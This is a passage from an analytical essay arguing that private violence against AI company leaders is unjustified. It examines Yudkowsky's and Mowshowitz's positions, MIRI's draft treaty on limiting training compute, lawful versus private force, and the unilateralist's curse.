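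Even if attacks fail only because one or two people carry them out, a coordinated campaign would be harder to achieve than the treaty it was meant to replace. The organisers would have to persuade a very large number of people to commit serious crimes and keep the plan secret, and a single informer could expose them all. A treaty also needs enormous cooperation, but its supporters can work in the open, answer objections and build on smaller laws along the way. One of Yudkowsky's commenters made a similar comparison, arguing that it would be a lot harder to overcome the armed forces of the United States, China and any other country that wanted to protect its AI industry than to win a legislative battle.

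This does not make a treaty likely. But many people despair of a treaty because they think governments and companies will never cooperate on such a scale, and anyone who thinks that has even less reason to put their hopes in a secret campaign.

### Is "it would not work" a conditional permission?

Yudkowsky says he focuses on effectiveness because the answer that violence would not work should convince anyone, while some readers would not believe him if he said that the people who fear extinction have morals. According to a commenter on his essay, people complained to him on Twitter that if his only objection to violence is that it would fail, he seems to permit it in cases where it would succeed. The commenter says he replied that he had said no such thing.

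In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz calls this complaint "perhaps the worst argument of all". He says people discuss whether violence works because that is less obvious than its immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts. He is right as a matter of logic, since telling a friend that robbing a bank won't solve his money problems doesn't imply approval of robberies that succeed.

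But the listeners have reason to worry, even though their logic is faulty. Beliefs about whether violence works can change quickly, and an AI company's employees would naturally like to know whether anything else would hold a believer back. Yudkowsky adds to this worry when he writes that there is no need for an upsetting conversation about terrible acts that would supposedly save the world, since they wouldn't save it. A suspicious reader will wonder how he thinks that conversation would go. One sympathetic commenter observed that people expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong and become uneasy when they get a long argument instead, because someone who departs from the usual moral rules might do anything.

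The two answers suit different audiences. Someone seriously considering an attack may have already talked himself out of his moral doubts, and may listen only to an argument about consequences. Everybody else wants to hear that attacking people is wrong. A movement can easily give both answers, as Mowshowitz does.

### Would violence be wrong even if it worked?

Mowshowitz rejects the moral premise as well as the factual one. He writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and the only force he accepts is the state's in enforcing the law. If he is right, people may not attack others even if doing so would make human survival more likely.

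Mowshowitz's readers objected that many states began in violence and that people are sometimes right to rebel against a corrupt state. This is a fair objection to a rule with no exceptions, and Mowshowitz says little in reply, since he is condemning an attack rather than writing a theory of revolution. But the movement doesn't need a rule that covers all of history. Someone can approve of the American Revolution and still think nobody may attack an executive in a country where people can vote, publish and sue.

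One reason for such a rule, which also counts against long blockades, is that other groups could use the same principle. Mowshowitz notes that some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against people who oppose it, on the grounds that AI can cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. If the moral premise allowed Yudkowsky's followers to attack Altman, it would also allow these supporters to attack Yudkowsky. Neither side could then appeal to a rule against killing, because both would have given it up.

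Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are well-known defenders of strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most when people decide what to do. One of their arguments is that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose one of the best acts available. But the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper limits this to acts that require comparatively little personal sacrifice and don't violate any serious moral constraint. The rule against killing is about as serious as a moral constraint can be, so this argument doesn't support violence.

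This does not prove that the constraint always holds. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but moderate deontologists make an exception when the stakes are high enough. *in defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this exception can apply to even the most serious constraints. Many people share this view. They would not kill one person to save two, but they are much less sure about killing one to save a million. The stakes in human extinction are surely high enough if any are.

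A moderate deontologist, who might permit killing one innocent person to save a million, would still want to know that the killing would save them. Someone who killed an innocent person and saved nobody could hardly appeal to the million who might have benefited. So anyone who makes an exception for extreme stakes must still ask whether violence works, and anyone who makes no exception will reject it either way. An advocate of violence would have to defeat both the moral objection and the objection that violence doesn't work, since either is enough to block the argument.

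### Should people trust their own reasoning about violence?

Yudkowsky made his own moral argument long before the current debate, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), which compares the human brain to corrupted hardware. He thinks humans evolved to believe sincerely that they were seizing power for everyone's benefit, and then to use that power for themselves. A person with such a brain doesn't notice the bias, because the conclusion looks like a fact about the world.

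Yudkowsky argues that if people can't detect the fault from the inside, they need rules that hold even when breaking them seems right. One of his examples forbids murder "even for the good of the tribe", and the reason he gives is the tribe's own good. He chose this wording deliberately, though it sounds contradictory. If the rule told people not to murder when it *seemed* to benefit the tribe, they would answer that in their case it really would.

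Yudkowsky applies this to the philosophers' example in which someone can save five people from a train only by pushing one person in front of it. The philosophers stipulate that the push will certainly work and that nothing else will. Yudkowsky says a human being can never know this. But he admits that this reply seems to him like a dodge, because people do face terrible choices.

Yudkowsky defends the rule against killing on the grounds that people who follow it do less harm, not that killing is wrong whatever its consequences. He describes this view as consequentialism "at one meta-level up". Readers compared it to the two-level theory of the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that ordinary people should mostly live by simple rules and that only an archangel with perfect knowledge could safely do without them. Yudkowsky's ethics therefore contains a conditional permission to kill,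 but only for beings without the human tendency to be corrupted by power, which excludes him. His position is much stricter than his critics suppose, but still weaker than Mowshowitz's rule.

The evolutionary story may not fit this case, because it is about people who gain power, and a person who attacks an executive is likely to go to prison. Such a person may still enjoy feeling like a hero or have anger to vent, and these motives can distort judgement just as greed can. The argument also doesn't depend on evolution, because simple arithmetic gives a similar result.

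Suppose that 100,000 people each consider killing someone for a great cause, and that killing would do more good than harm in only 100 of those cases. Suppose also that they recognise all 100 of these cases and are mistaken about only 2% of the others. Then 2,098 people conclude that killing is justified, and 1,998 of them are wrong. The numbers are invented, but they show how people whose judgement is 98% reliable could be wrong about 95% of the time when they conclude that they should kill. This happens whenever justified cases are rare enough, and almost everyone thinks that they are very rare.

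A harder objection is that if human reasoning is so unreliable, people should also distrust long arguments that superintelligence will cause extinction. Yudkowsky's rule, however, calls for particular distrust of conclusions that favour breaking a moral rule, such as the one against murder. People who forecast extinction can also publish their reasons and let thousands of others look for mistakes, whereas someone planning an attack can't invite that criticism without giving the plan away.

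## Why do some who call for state force reject private force?

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an article in TIME that his opponents still quote against him. The Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country that had not joined the ban built a large cluster of AI chips, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

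Yudkowsky accepts an air force firing a missile but condemns a private individual throwing a petrol bomb at a gate. Many of his critics think anyone who supports the state attack has no good reason to oppose the private one.

### What did the article propose?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that opponents invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or even "nuking" data centres. Futurism presented his earlier article as a call to bomb data centres, though it also printed his actual sentence. The paraphrase is fairly accurate about the means, since an airstrike involves bombs or missiles, but it leaves out who would act and when. In the article, allied governments use force to protect an existing ban, whereas the paraphrase could equally describe one man attacking one building.

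The claim that Yudkowsky called for nuclear strikes is false. A volunteer fact-checker's note on Twitter, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), pointed out that he had called for treaties, not nuclear strikes. He did, however, write that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should run some risk of one. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is harsh but has a basis in that sentence. Two days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the risk that another country would retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional strike. He still supported the taboo against using them first.

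When someone on Twitter asked how many deaths he would accept to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to form "a viable reproductive population". He later withdrew this answer, deleting the post because he worried that some would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. But he has not withdrawn the view that states should accept some risk of retaliation, and he repeated it in 2026.

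Arguments about the article often run together three claims:

1. States may legitimately use force to enforce a ban on superintelligence.
2. The treaty that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, proposes is wise.
3. Private people may enforce such a ban before it exists.

Yudkowsky believes that the treaty is wise and that states may enforce a ban, but he denies that private people may enforce it. Vice complains that his plan could cause a nuclear war. That may be a very good reason to think the treaty unwise, but it has no bearing on whether he supports private attacks.

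### What makes force lawful?

Yudkowsky defended his distinction between lawful and unlawful force the day after the TIME article appeared. He thinks laws restricting new housing are wrong and admits that the state ultimately backs them with guns, but he said he would not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them. The example has seemed less far-fetched since someone fired at a councilman's front door in Indianapolis in 2026.

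In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that state force differs from private force because people can predict and avoid it, though he concedes that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it. In a well-run country, force comes from a few sources, such as the national government and the city, and almost anyone can learn their rules. People who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them over taxes. The rules may still be unjust, but even a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest knows how to keep the soldiers away.

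Under a ban on superintelligence, Sam Altman could avoid punishment by reading the rule and obeying it, but he has no such way to avoid private violence. One attacker might want him to resign, another might want OpenAI to close, and a third might want to punish him for what he has already done. His employees also can't know whether they are targets.

But force needs more than predictability to be lawful. Suppose a secret group published a clear rule and attacked only people who broke it. People could predict and avoid the violence, yet nearly everyone would rightly call it terrorism. Yudkowsky's short list of sources helps explain why, because if one group may issue rules, so may its enemies. A researcher could then face attack from one group if she continued her work and from another if she stopped.

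John Locke gave an older answer in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that without a government everyone may punish wrongdoers, and that people set up governments partly because they are bad judges in their own cases. A citizen can challenge a law in court or vote for people who will repeal it, but has no way to appeal against the judgement of a secret group. Yudkowsky's account needs a similar argument, though he says little about it.

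### How would the treaty work?

MIRI's treaty would control AI by restricting access to chips. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide in large numbers. Governments would gather these chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

According to MIRI's May 2026 summary, the draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Monitors would watch any training run above 10²² operations. The treaty would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations, and all training above 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times that limit, so companies could not legally train even a leading 2023 model again.

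The rules for clusters start at the capacity of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, so they exclude most household and personal use. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Exempting smaller clusters therefore weakens the rules only slightly.

MIRI's full report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes that governments register their clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips. The report cites arms-control precedents for such disclosure. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, governments exchanged inventories of their largest warships, and under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their strategic weapons.

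Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. MIRI's *Article VII* suggests tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and heat, among other methods. The treaty's agency could also rerun a data centre's declared work at the agency's own facility to check that the operator had told the truth.

MIRI's *Article II* defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. This will catch some harmless projects, but developers can learn and obey the rule because counting operations is much easier than predicting what a finished system might do.

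MIRI's *Article XII* says that, except in emergencies, governments should try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. If these fail, governments may sabotage the project by computer, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military action, while minimising harm to civilians. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the text a preliminary draft and says, "We are not policy experts".

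### How good is the nuclear analogy?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main model for these proposals. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on it and on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yudkowsky uses the nuclear case to answer people who say that only a worldwide tyranny could ban superintelligence. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Most people have never had to do anything for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he argues that a ban on superintelligence would require about as little of them, since very few people plan to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

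This is a good answer to the charge of tyranny, but the analogy is weaker evidence that the ban would succeed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The world has survived these failures, so people can reasonably call the treaty a success. But by Yudkowsky's account, the world would not survive even one unauthorised superintelligence, so a ban with as many failures as the nuclear treaty would have failed completely.

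That is why Yudkowsky wants the ban to cover countries that never agreed to it. MIRI's *Article I* would deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and Yudkowsky would have governments bomb a data centre that one of those countries built anyway. The nuclear treaty has no such provisions, and no clause of it authorised Israel and the United States to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

### Can a state's force be as arbitrary as a private attacker's?

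Yudkowsky says he is describing a high-functioning state, and many states are not like that. A reader who lives in Russia commented on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the distinction between lawful and unlawful violence had seemed strangely unintuitive. The reader wrote that Russian laws on fraud and extremism are so broad that practically everyone breaks one, which lets officials choose whom to punish. Under such laws, people cannot avoid state force by learning the rules.

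By Yudkowsky's definition, arbitrary force isn't lawful even when a police officer uses it. But a government's failure to follow rules doesn't permit private attacks, since people who already fear arbitrary police are no safer when private gunmen also act arbitrarily.

Such a government might still enforce a treaty, because it doesn't have to be virtuous to cooperate. The same reader noted that Russian technology companies obeyed when the government told them to block customers who used software to get around censorship. An autocrat who feared superintelligence could probably shut down a data centre quickly. He might also use the ban as an excuse to seize his critics' computers, which is a real drawback of the proposal.

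MIRI does not approve of force merely because a government uses it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers consider a future in which countries slow one another's AI projects by sabotage and threats. They conclude that this future carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, unlike one with an agreed halt. States would carry out the sabotage, but each would be acting on its own judgement.

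Another commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states are what provide it. The commenter cited the war between the English Parliament and Charles I in the 1640s, arguing that Parliament's use of force was legitimate because it upheld norms the king was violating, not because Parliament was already part of the state. The commenter concluded that people with no other recourse may sometimes act against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

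The history is a strong objection to the view that holding office is enough, but it doesn't support the conclusion about private action. Parliament was a public assembly defending rights that the king had acknowledged in 1628, and people could read and dispute its case. Nobody has established a comparable rule against building advanced AI. The best candidate is the ancient norm against endangering other people's lives, but people disagree about whether AI companies are violating it. They can seek recourse by voting, protesting or suing.

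The war also shows why it is dangerous for armed people to decide for themselves who is being faithful to the rules. Parliament had raised an army to defend its rights, but in December 1648 soldiers from that army kept out members who wanted to negotiate with the king. The remaining members set up the court that condemned him.

### May states strike a country that never signed?

Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening a country that had not signed with an airstrike would be "extraordinary". He offered one precedent, Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, and suggested that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

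A commenter on a forum copy of the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* agreed with Israel's decision to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but pointed out that the attack was illegal and that no treaty had authorised it. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. Historians also dispute its benefits. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, has argued that the attack drove Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme.

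The UN Charter forbids countries to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. MIRI's draft mentions an appeal to the Council but does not require its approval for military action. If the Council refused, an airstrike might break international law even if it were predictable. The allies would have agreed among themselves, but they would be acting unilaterally towards the country they bombed, which would have agreed to nothing. This is a difficulty for an argument that relies on force being lawful.

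The UN Security Council could solve part of the problem. It can impose duties on every country, including those that never signed a treaty, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. If the great powers agreed on a ban, they could use the Council to make it binding on every country and to authorise force against a small country that defied it. The Council couldn't authorise force against Russia or China without that country's consent, because each has a veto.

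Those are also the cases in which a strike would be most dangerous. Critics ask what would happen if China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States closed OpenAI. Americans would almost certainly refuse, hide their data centres and perhaps speed up AI development. It isn't obvious why a nuclear-armed country facing Yudkowsky's threat would behave differently.

He replies that wars often start because one country fails to understand what another will fight over. He would have the United States and China tell North Korea plainly that its data centre terrified them and that they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, since that "wouldn't end well for them". He also thinks Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. But one reader replied that Hitler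 had listened to his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing. If so, plainer words might not have helped, because a country that expects a bluff can dismiss even a blunt threat.

Whether a strike is wise depends heavily on the target. Suppose an illegal data centre has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and destroying it would remove that risk. With eight billion people alive, the strike would save 80 million lives on average. If it also had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, it would take 50 million lives on average, fewer than it saved. Against a country whose arsenal could kill five billion people, the same 5% chance of war would take 250 million lives on average, more than the strike would save unless the data centre's chance of causing extinction exceeded about 3%.

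These numbers are invented, and people who also count future generations will put more weight on extinction. But they help explain why someone who thinks superintelligence means near-certain death can disagree sharply about the same policy with someone who puts the risk at 1%. Both also have to allow for faulty intelligence reports. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and a data center is harder to interpret from outside than a reactor.

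### What follows if the law never comes?

Yudkowsky's rejection of private force has never depended on confidence that a treaty was coming. In 2023, he did not expect governments to adopt his policy, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." When a reader later asked him, "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?", another reader answered that, from Yudkowsky's point of view, what follows is extinction.

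He doesn't claim that unlawful force is always wrong, either. In 2023 he said that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in Virginia in 1859. But Brown fought for enslaved people who could not vote or testify against their owners. People who fear superintelligence have those rights but have not yet persuaded enough of their fellow citizens.

The legitimacy of state enforcement does not pass to private people when a legislature fails to act. For example, someone may be right that the government should tax the rich more heavily, but that doesn't permit him to steal money from a rich neighbour's house and send it to the treasury. The state's permission to collect taxes depends on a public law, equal treatment and a right of appeal, none of which a burglar can provide.

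The case for the treaty doesn't justify private force either. The treaty could work because it would apply to every country at once, whereas an attack on one company leaves the others to carry on. Private force can therefore be useless or harmful even if the treaty is a good idea.

A private person would also have no agreed rules to enforce, because governments have not adopted a limit of 10²⁴ operations and no agency exists that could authorise a safe project or hear a developer's defence. Even under MIRI's draft treaty, a government that suspected a violation would normally have to try measures such as sanctions before it used force. An attacker who claimed to be enforcing the treaty early would therefore be breaking its rules as well as the criminal law.

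## What goes wrong when each person decides alone?

Someone who tries to enforce a law that doesn't exist yet has only his own judgement to go on. He may be selfish or angry, but he can go wrong even with good motives. When many well-meaning people could each carry out the same risky act alone, the act happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. If the act is harmful, the person who thinks most highly of it has usually overestimated its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

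In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the whole world gets cooler. In a real case, a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

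The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders can only guess what an oil field is worth, the one with the highest guess wins and therefore often pays too much.

### How likely is it that someone acts?

Suppose N people could each carry out an act whose true value to the world is V, where a positive V means the act does more good than harm. Nobody knows V, so each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When V is negative, each person has a probability p of acting wrongly because the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero.

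Each person then refrains with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the probability that all N people refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues consider an act with a true value of −1, where each person's error in estimating that value follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly judges the act worthwhile only if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time, so each person is right about 84% of the time. With five people judging independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%.

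| Number of people | Chance that at least one acts | Average value of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.44 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.87 |

The last column shows that the most optimistic person's estimate rises with group size. In a group of five, that person thinks, on average, that this harmful act would do slightly more good than harm. In a group of 20, the net benefit they expect is, on average, almost as large as the net harm the act would actually do.

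In the model, nobody is selfish, and people are as likely to guess too low as too high. But the low guesses don't cancel out the high ones, because someone who guesses low and does nothing can't undo the action of someone who guesses high. The curse is in a sense the reverse of the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which shows that if voters judge independently and are each right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Under the curse, a larger group does worse because its highest guess tends to be further off, even though its average guess is more accurate.

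A movement in which almost everyone has good judgment can still produce a harmful attack. Suppose an attack is so clearly harmful that only one person in 740 would misjudge it. If 1,000 people consider it independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 74%.

### What are the remedies?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who want to serve the common good and could each act alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the group's tendency to act too often. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

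The simplest remedy is for people to share evidence and talk, since two people may disagree only because one knows something the other doesn't. But discussion is slow, and people may not know who else is considering the same act. Sharing the information can also be dangerous. If scientists accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, they couldn't ask the whole world whether to publish the details, because asking properly would mean revealing them.

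People can also discount their own estimates, as a careful bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad acts are equally common and most are close to neutral, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. With four people, this reduces the chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 from 50% to 9%. An act worth +1 would still happen 94% of the time, because only one of the four has to see its merit.

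*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why a rational person would discount their own judgement. My decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others must all think acting is a bad idea. Since they are as sensible as I am, I have probably missed something. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody acts whatever they think, so I learn nothing from the others' inaction and should trust my own judgement after all.

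People can reduce this problem by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. The essay considers 15 people who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Their impressions are right 75% of the time, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly staying silent. Each person with a favourable impression should then publish with a probability of about 15%. By the essay's formulas, this lowers the chance that a harmful paper comes out from about 99% to 43%, but a good paper then stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would work much better, making either mistake only about 2% of the time.

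The last remedy is to let someone else decide. People can keep their own opinions and still defer in what they do, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would help. With five people and the act worth −1, that rule would cut the chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%, because only one person's error could cause it. A majority vote would cut it to about 3%. If people can't hold a vote, they can consider whether a majority would approve. If a suitable law or institution exists, they can defer to that.

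In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. No AI company stopped work in the same way after the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause.

### When is the argument weaker?

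The calculations assume that people make errors independently, but people who talk to one another often make the same ones. If all five people make the same error, the chance that one of them carries out the harmful act is 16%, the same as for one person alone. But the chance that a vote gives the wrong answer rises from 3% to 16%, so voting no longer helps.

Agreement within either side of the AI debate is less reassuring than it looks, because many people who fear superintelligence have read the same few writers, and employees of AI companies have their own shared assumptions. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. A majority vote there would only reflect the guru's opinion.

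The essay itself raises a more basic objection, that most societies already punish dissent too much, so a principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress. It lists people who defied those around them and were right, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery.

In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that under their principle, Galileo seemingly should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing. They reply that successful dissidents may be better remembered than those who did damage. They also suggest that people in the past were far too obedient, so a tendency to act alone may have partly corrected a worse fault. They accept that if people are still too obedient, removing only the curse could do harm.

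But most of the heroes on the list didn't expose everyone else to an irreversible risk. If Semmelweis had been wrong, some doctors in Vienna would have washed their hands unnecessarily, and he could tell whether he was right by counting deaths. The people Tubman led out of slavery wanted to go. Galileo published arguments that anyone could check. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, and his dissent made an irreversible act less likely.

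Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the imagined vote need not be limited to people who could have leaked the papers. The American public might well have voted to see them. A commenter on the essay adds that many people with access had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were not impartial.

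Ellsberg also gave other people information and left them to decide what to do about the war, whereas a saboteur tries to take the decision away from them. Some leaks are more harmful. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff thought that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and the information could not be made secret again. An AI company employee who releases evidence that a model is dangerous is more like Ellsberg, while one who releases the dangerous model itself is more like the magazine.

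The unilateralist's curse can also affect reversible acts, although less severely. People waste effort undoing one another's mistakes, and they may not notice the damage in time. But a mistaken blockade that lasts an afternoon does far less harm than a mistaken killing, so a person considering a killing needs to be much more cautious about acting alone.

The curse can also make a group do too little. If any one person can veto a good act, the most pessimistic person decides. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. By the same arithmetic, if an act is worth +1 and any of five people can block it, there is a 58% chance that somebody wrongly does so.

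The unilateralist's curse applies equally to anyone who wants to decide alone whether AI should go ahead, so it isn't an argument for caution about AI as such. If a treaty needs every government's signature, the government that likes it least can block it, so the curse can prevent a good ban on superintelligence. But people who attack a laboratory to stop its work are also trying to impose a veto. If any one of thousands of frightened people could halt AI, somebody probably would, even if AI would have done more good than harm.

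### Are the AI companies unilateralists?

Many activists say AI companies were the first to act without others' consent. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of "unilaterally building" a technology that they admit could kill everyone. The article compares them to a fertiliser company that announces its new compound might explode and kill everybody in North America. The authorities would surely stop that company, even if it promised better harvests.

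The company heads admit part of the criticism. According to the article, Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, because he would resent being left out of such decisions himself, but the board never appeared. In November 2025, a CBS News interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, and he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). In the same interview, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Three months later, he said that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

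The charge is partly about judgement and partly about consent. The curse supports the complaint about judgement, because several companies could each build a superintelligence and the most confident one can go ahead whatever the others think. Armstrong (2016) argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society can usually tolerate this kind of overconfidence. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later trials will look for them. He thought the curse was most dangerous where nobody would catch the mistake, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three.

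But the companies don't fit the model exactly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good and that the act has the same value whoever does it. AI companies also want profits, which gives them a second way to go wrong. And each may believe its own superintelligence would be safer than a rival's.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race between two developers. In the model, a developer that believes its own system is the safer one has more reason to race as its fear of catastrophe grows, because it becomes more afraid of losing to its rival. The paper describes this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, although the cause is rivalry rather than random error. If the model is even roughly right, sincere fear of extinction won't by itself make a company slow down.

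The complaint about consent would hold even if a company's estimate were accurate, because the company would still be exposing people to a risk they had not accepted. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." The companies can answer that no inventor asks the whole world for permission and that their customers use chatbots willingly, which is a fair defence of selling a chatbot but not of building a superintelligence that could kill people who never used it.

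An agreement among the companies would help, but it would be a poor substitute for a law. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out an act can be skewed, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have developed the ability. For example, a researcher who left an AI company because she thought the work was too dangerous would have no vote. In the 2013 version of their paper, they also warn that their principle could help powerful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, cooperate against everyone else.

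A national law is better because it gives people outside the industry a say. But the same problem can then arise between countries, since the most optimistic one may allow what the others forbid. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good argument for international control of superintelligence, preferably under rules that don't let one reluctant government block everything.

### Does the companies' conduct give individuals a licence?

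If the companies are wrong to gamble with other people's lives on their own judgement and without consent, it is hard to see how a private attacker could be right to do the same. The companies' conduct is a reason for somebody with authority over them to restrain them, but it doesn't give that authority to anyone who is alarmed by it.

A bystander who sees a man aim a gun at a crowd doesn't need to hold a vote before knocking it out of his hand. Nearly everyone who saw the gun would reach the same conclusion, so there is little danger that only the most mistaken person would act. A supporter of direct action might use this example to argue that stopping a risk is different from creating one. But estimates of the risk from AI run from almost nothing to near certainty, and the curse is strongest when people disagree this widely.

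Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, but many thousands of people could attack one of them, so a misjudgment is much more likely among the potential attackers than among the companies.

Some activists say that they aren't acting on their own judgement. In one statement, Stop AI claimed to exercise "the will of the people". It cited the 2023 poll result it often quotes and another poll in which 76% agreed that AI policy should aim to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. Citing polls resembles the test of asking what a majority would approve, and it is better than ignoring the public. But the pollsters asked about policy and regulators, not about private groups that block office doors. Someone can want the government to restrict AI and still object to a blockade, so the polls are much stronger evidence for regulation than for illegal protest.

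Some of the companies' harshest critics make the same distinction. *You can't trust violence*, written after the attack on Altman's home, argues that AI endangers everyone and that governments could hardly have a more legitimate reason to use force, but it denounces private violence. The Truthdig article calls the race to superintelligence a tyranny and tells its readers to boycott AI, join protests and call their representatives.

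## Do radical tactics help or harm a cause?

Social scientists have studied for decades whether violence and disruption help political movements, but almost none have looked at movements about AI. A tactic can affect how people see the activists who use it, how they see the cause, and what governments and companies do. A group can get what it wants even if it becomes widely disliked, and public approval doesn't guarantee that anything will change.

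### Do violent campaigns fail more often?

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the American political scientist Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, a scholar of nonviolent conflict, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nearly all the campaigns sought to bring down a government, expel a foreign occupier or win independence for a territory. In 2006, before the study, Chenoweth suspected that only violent force had achieved major political change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019).

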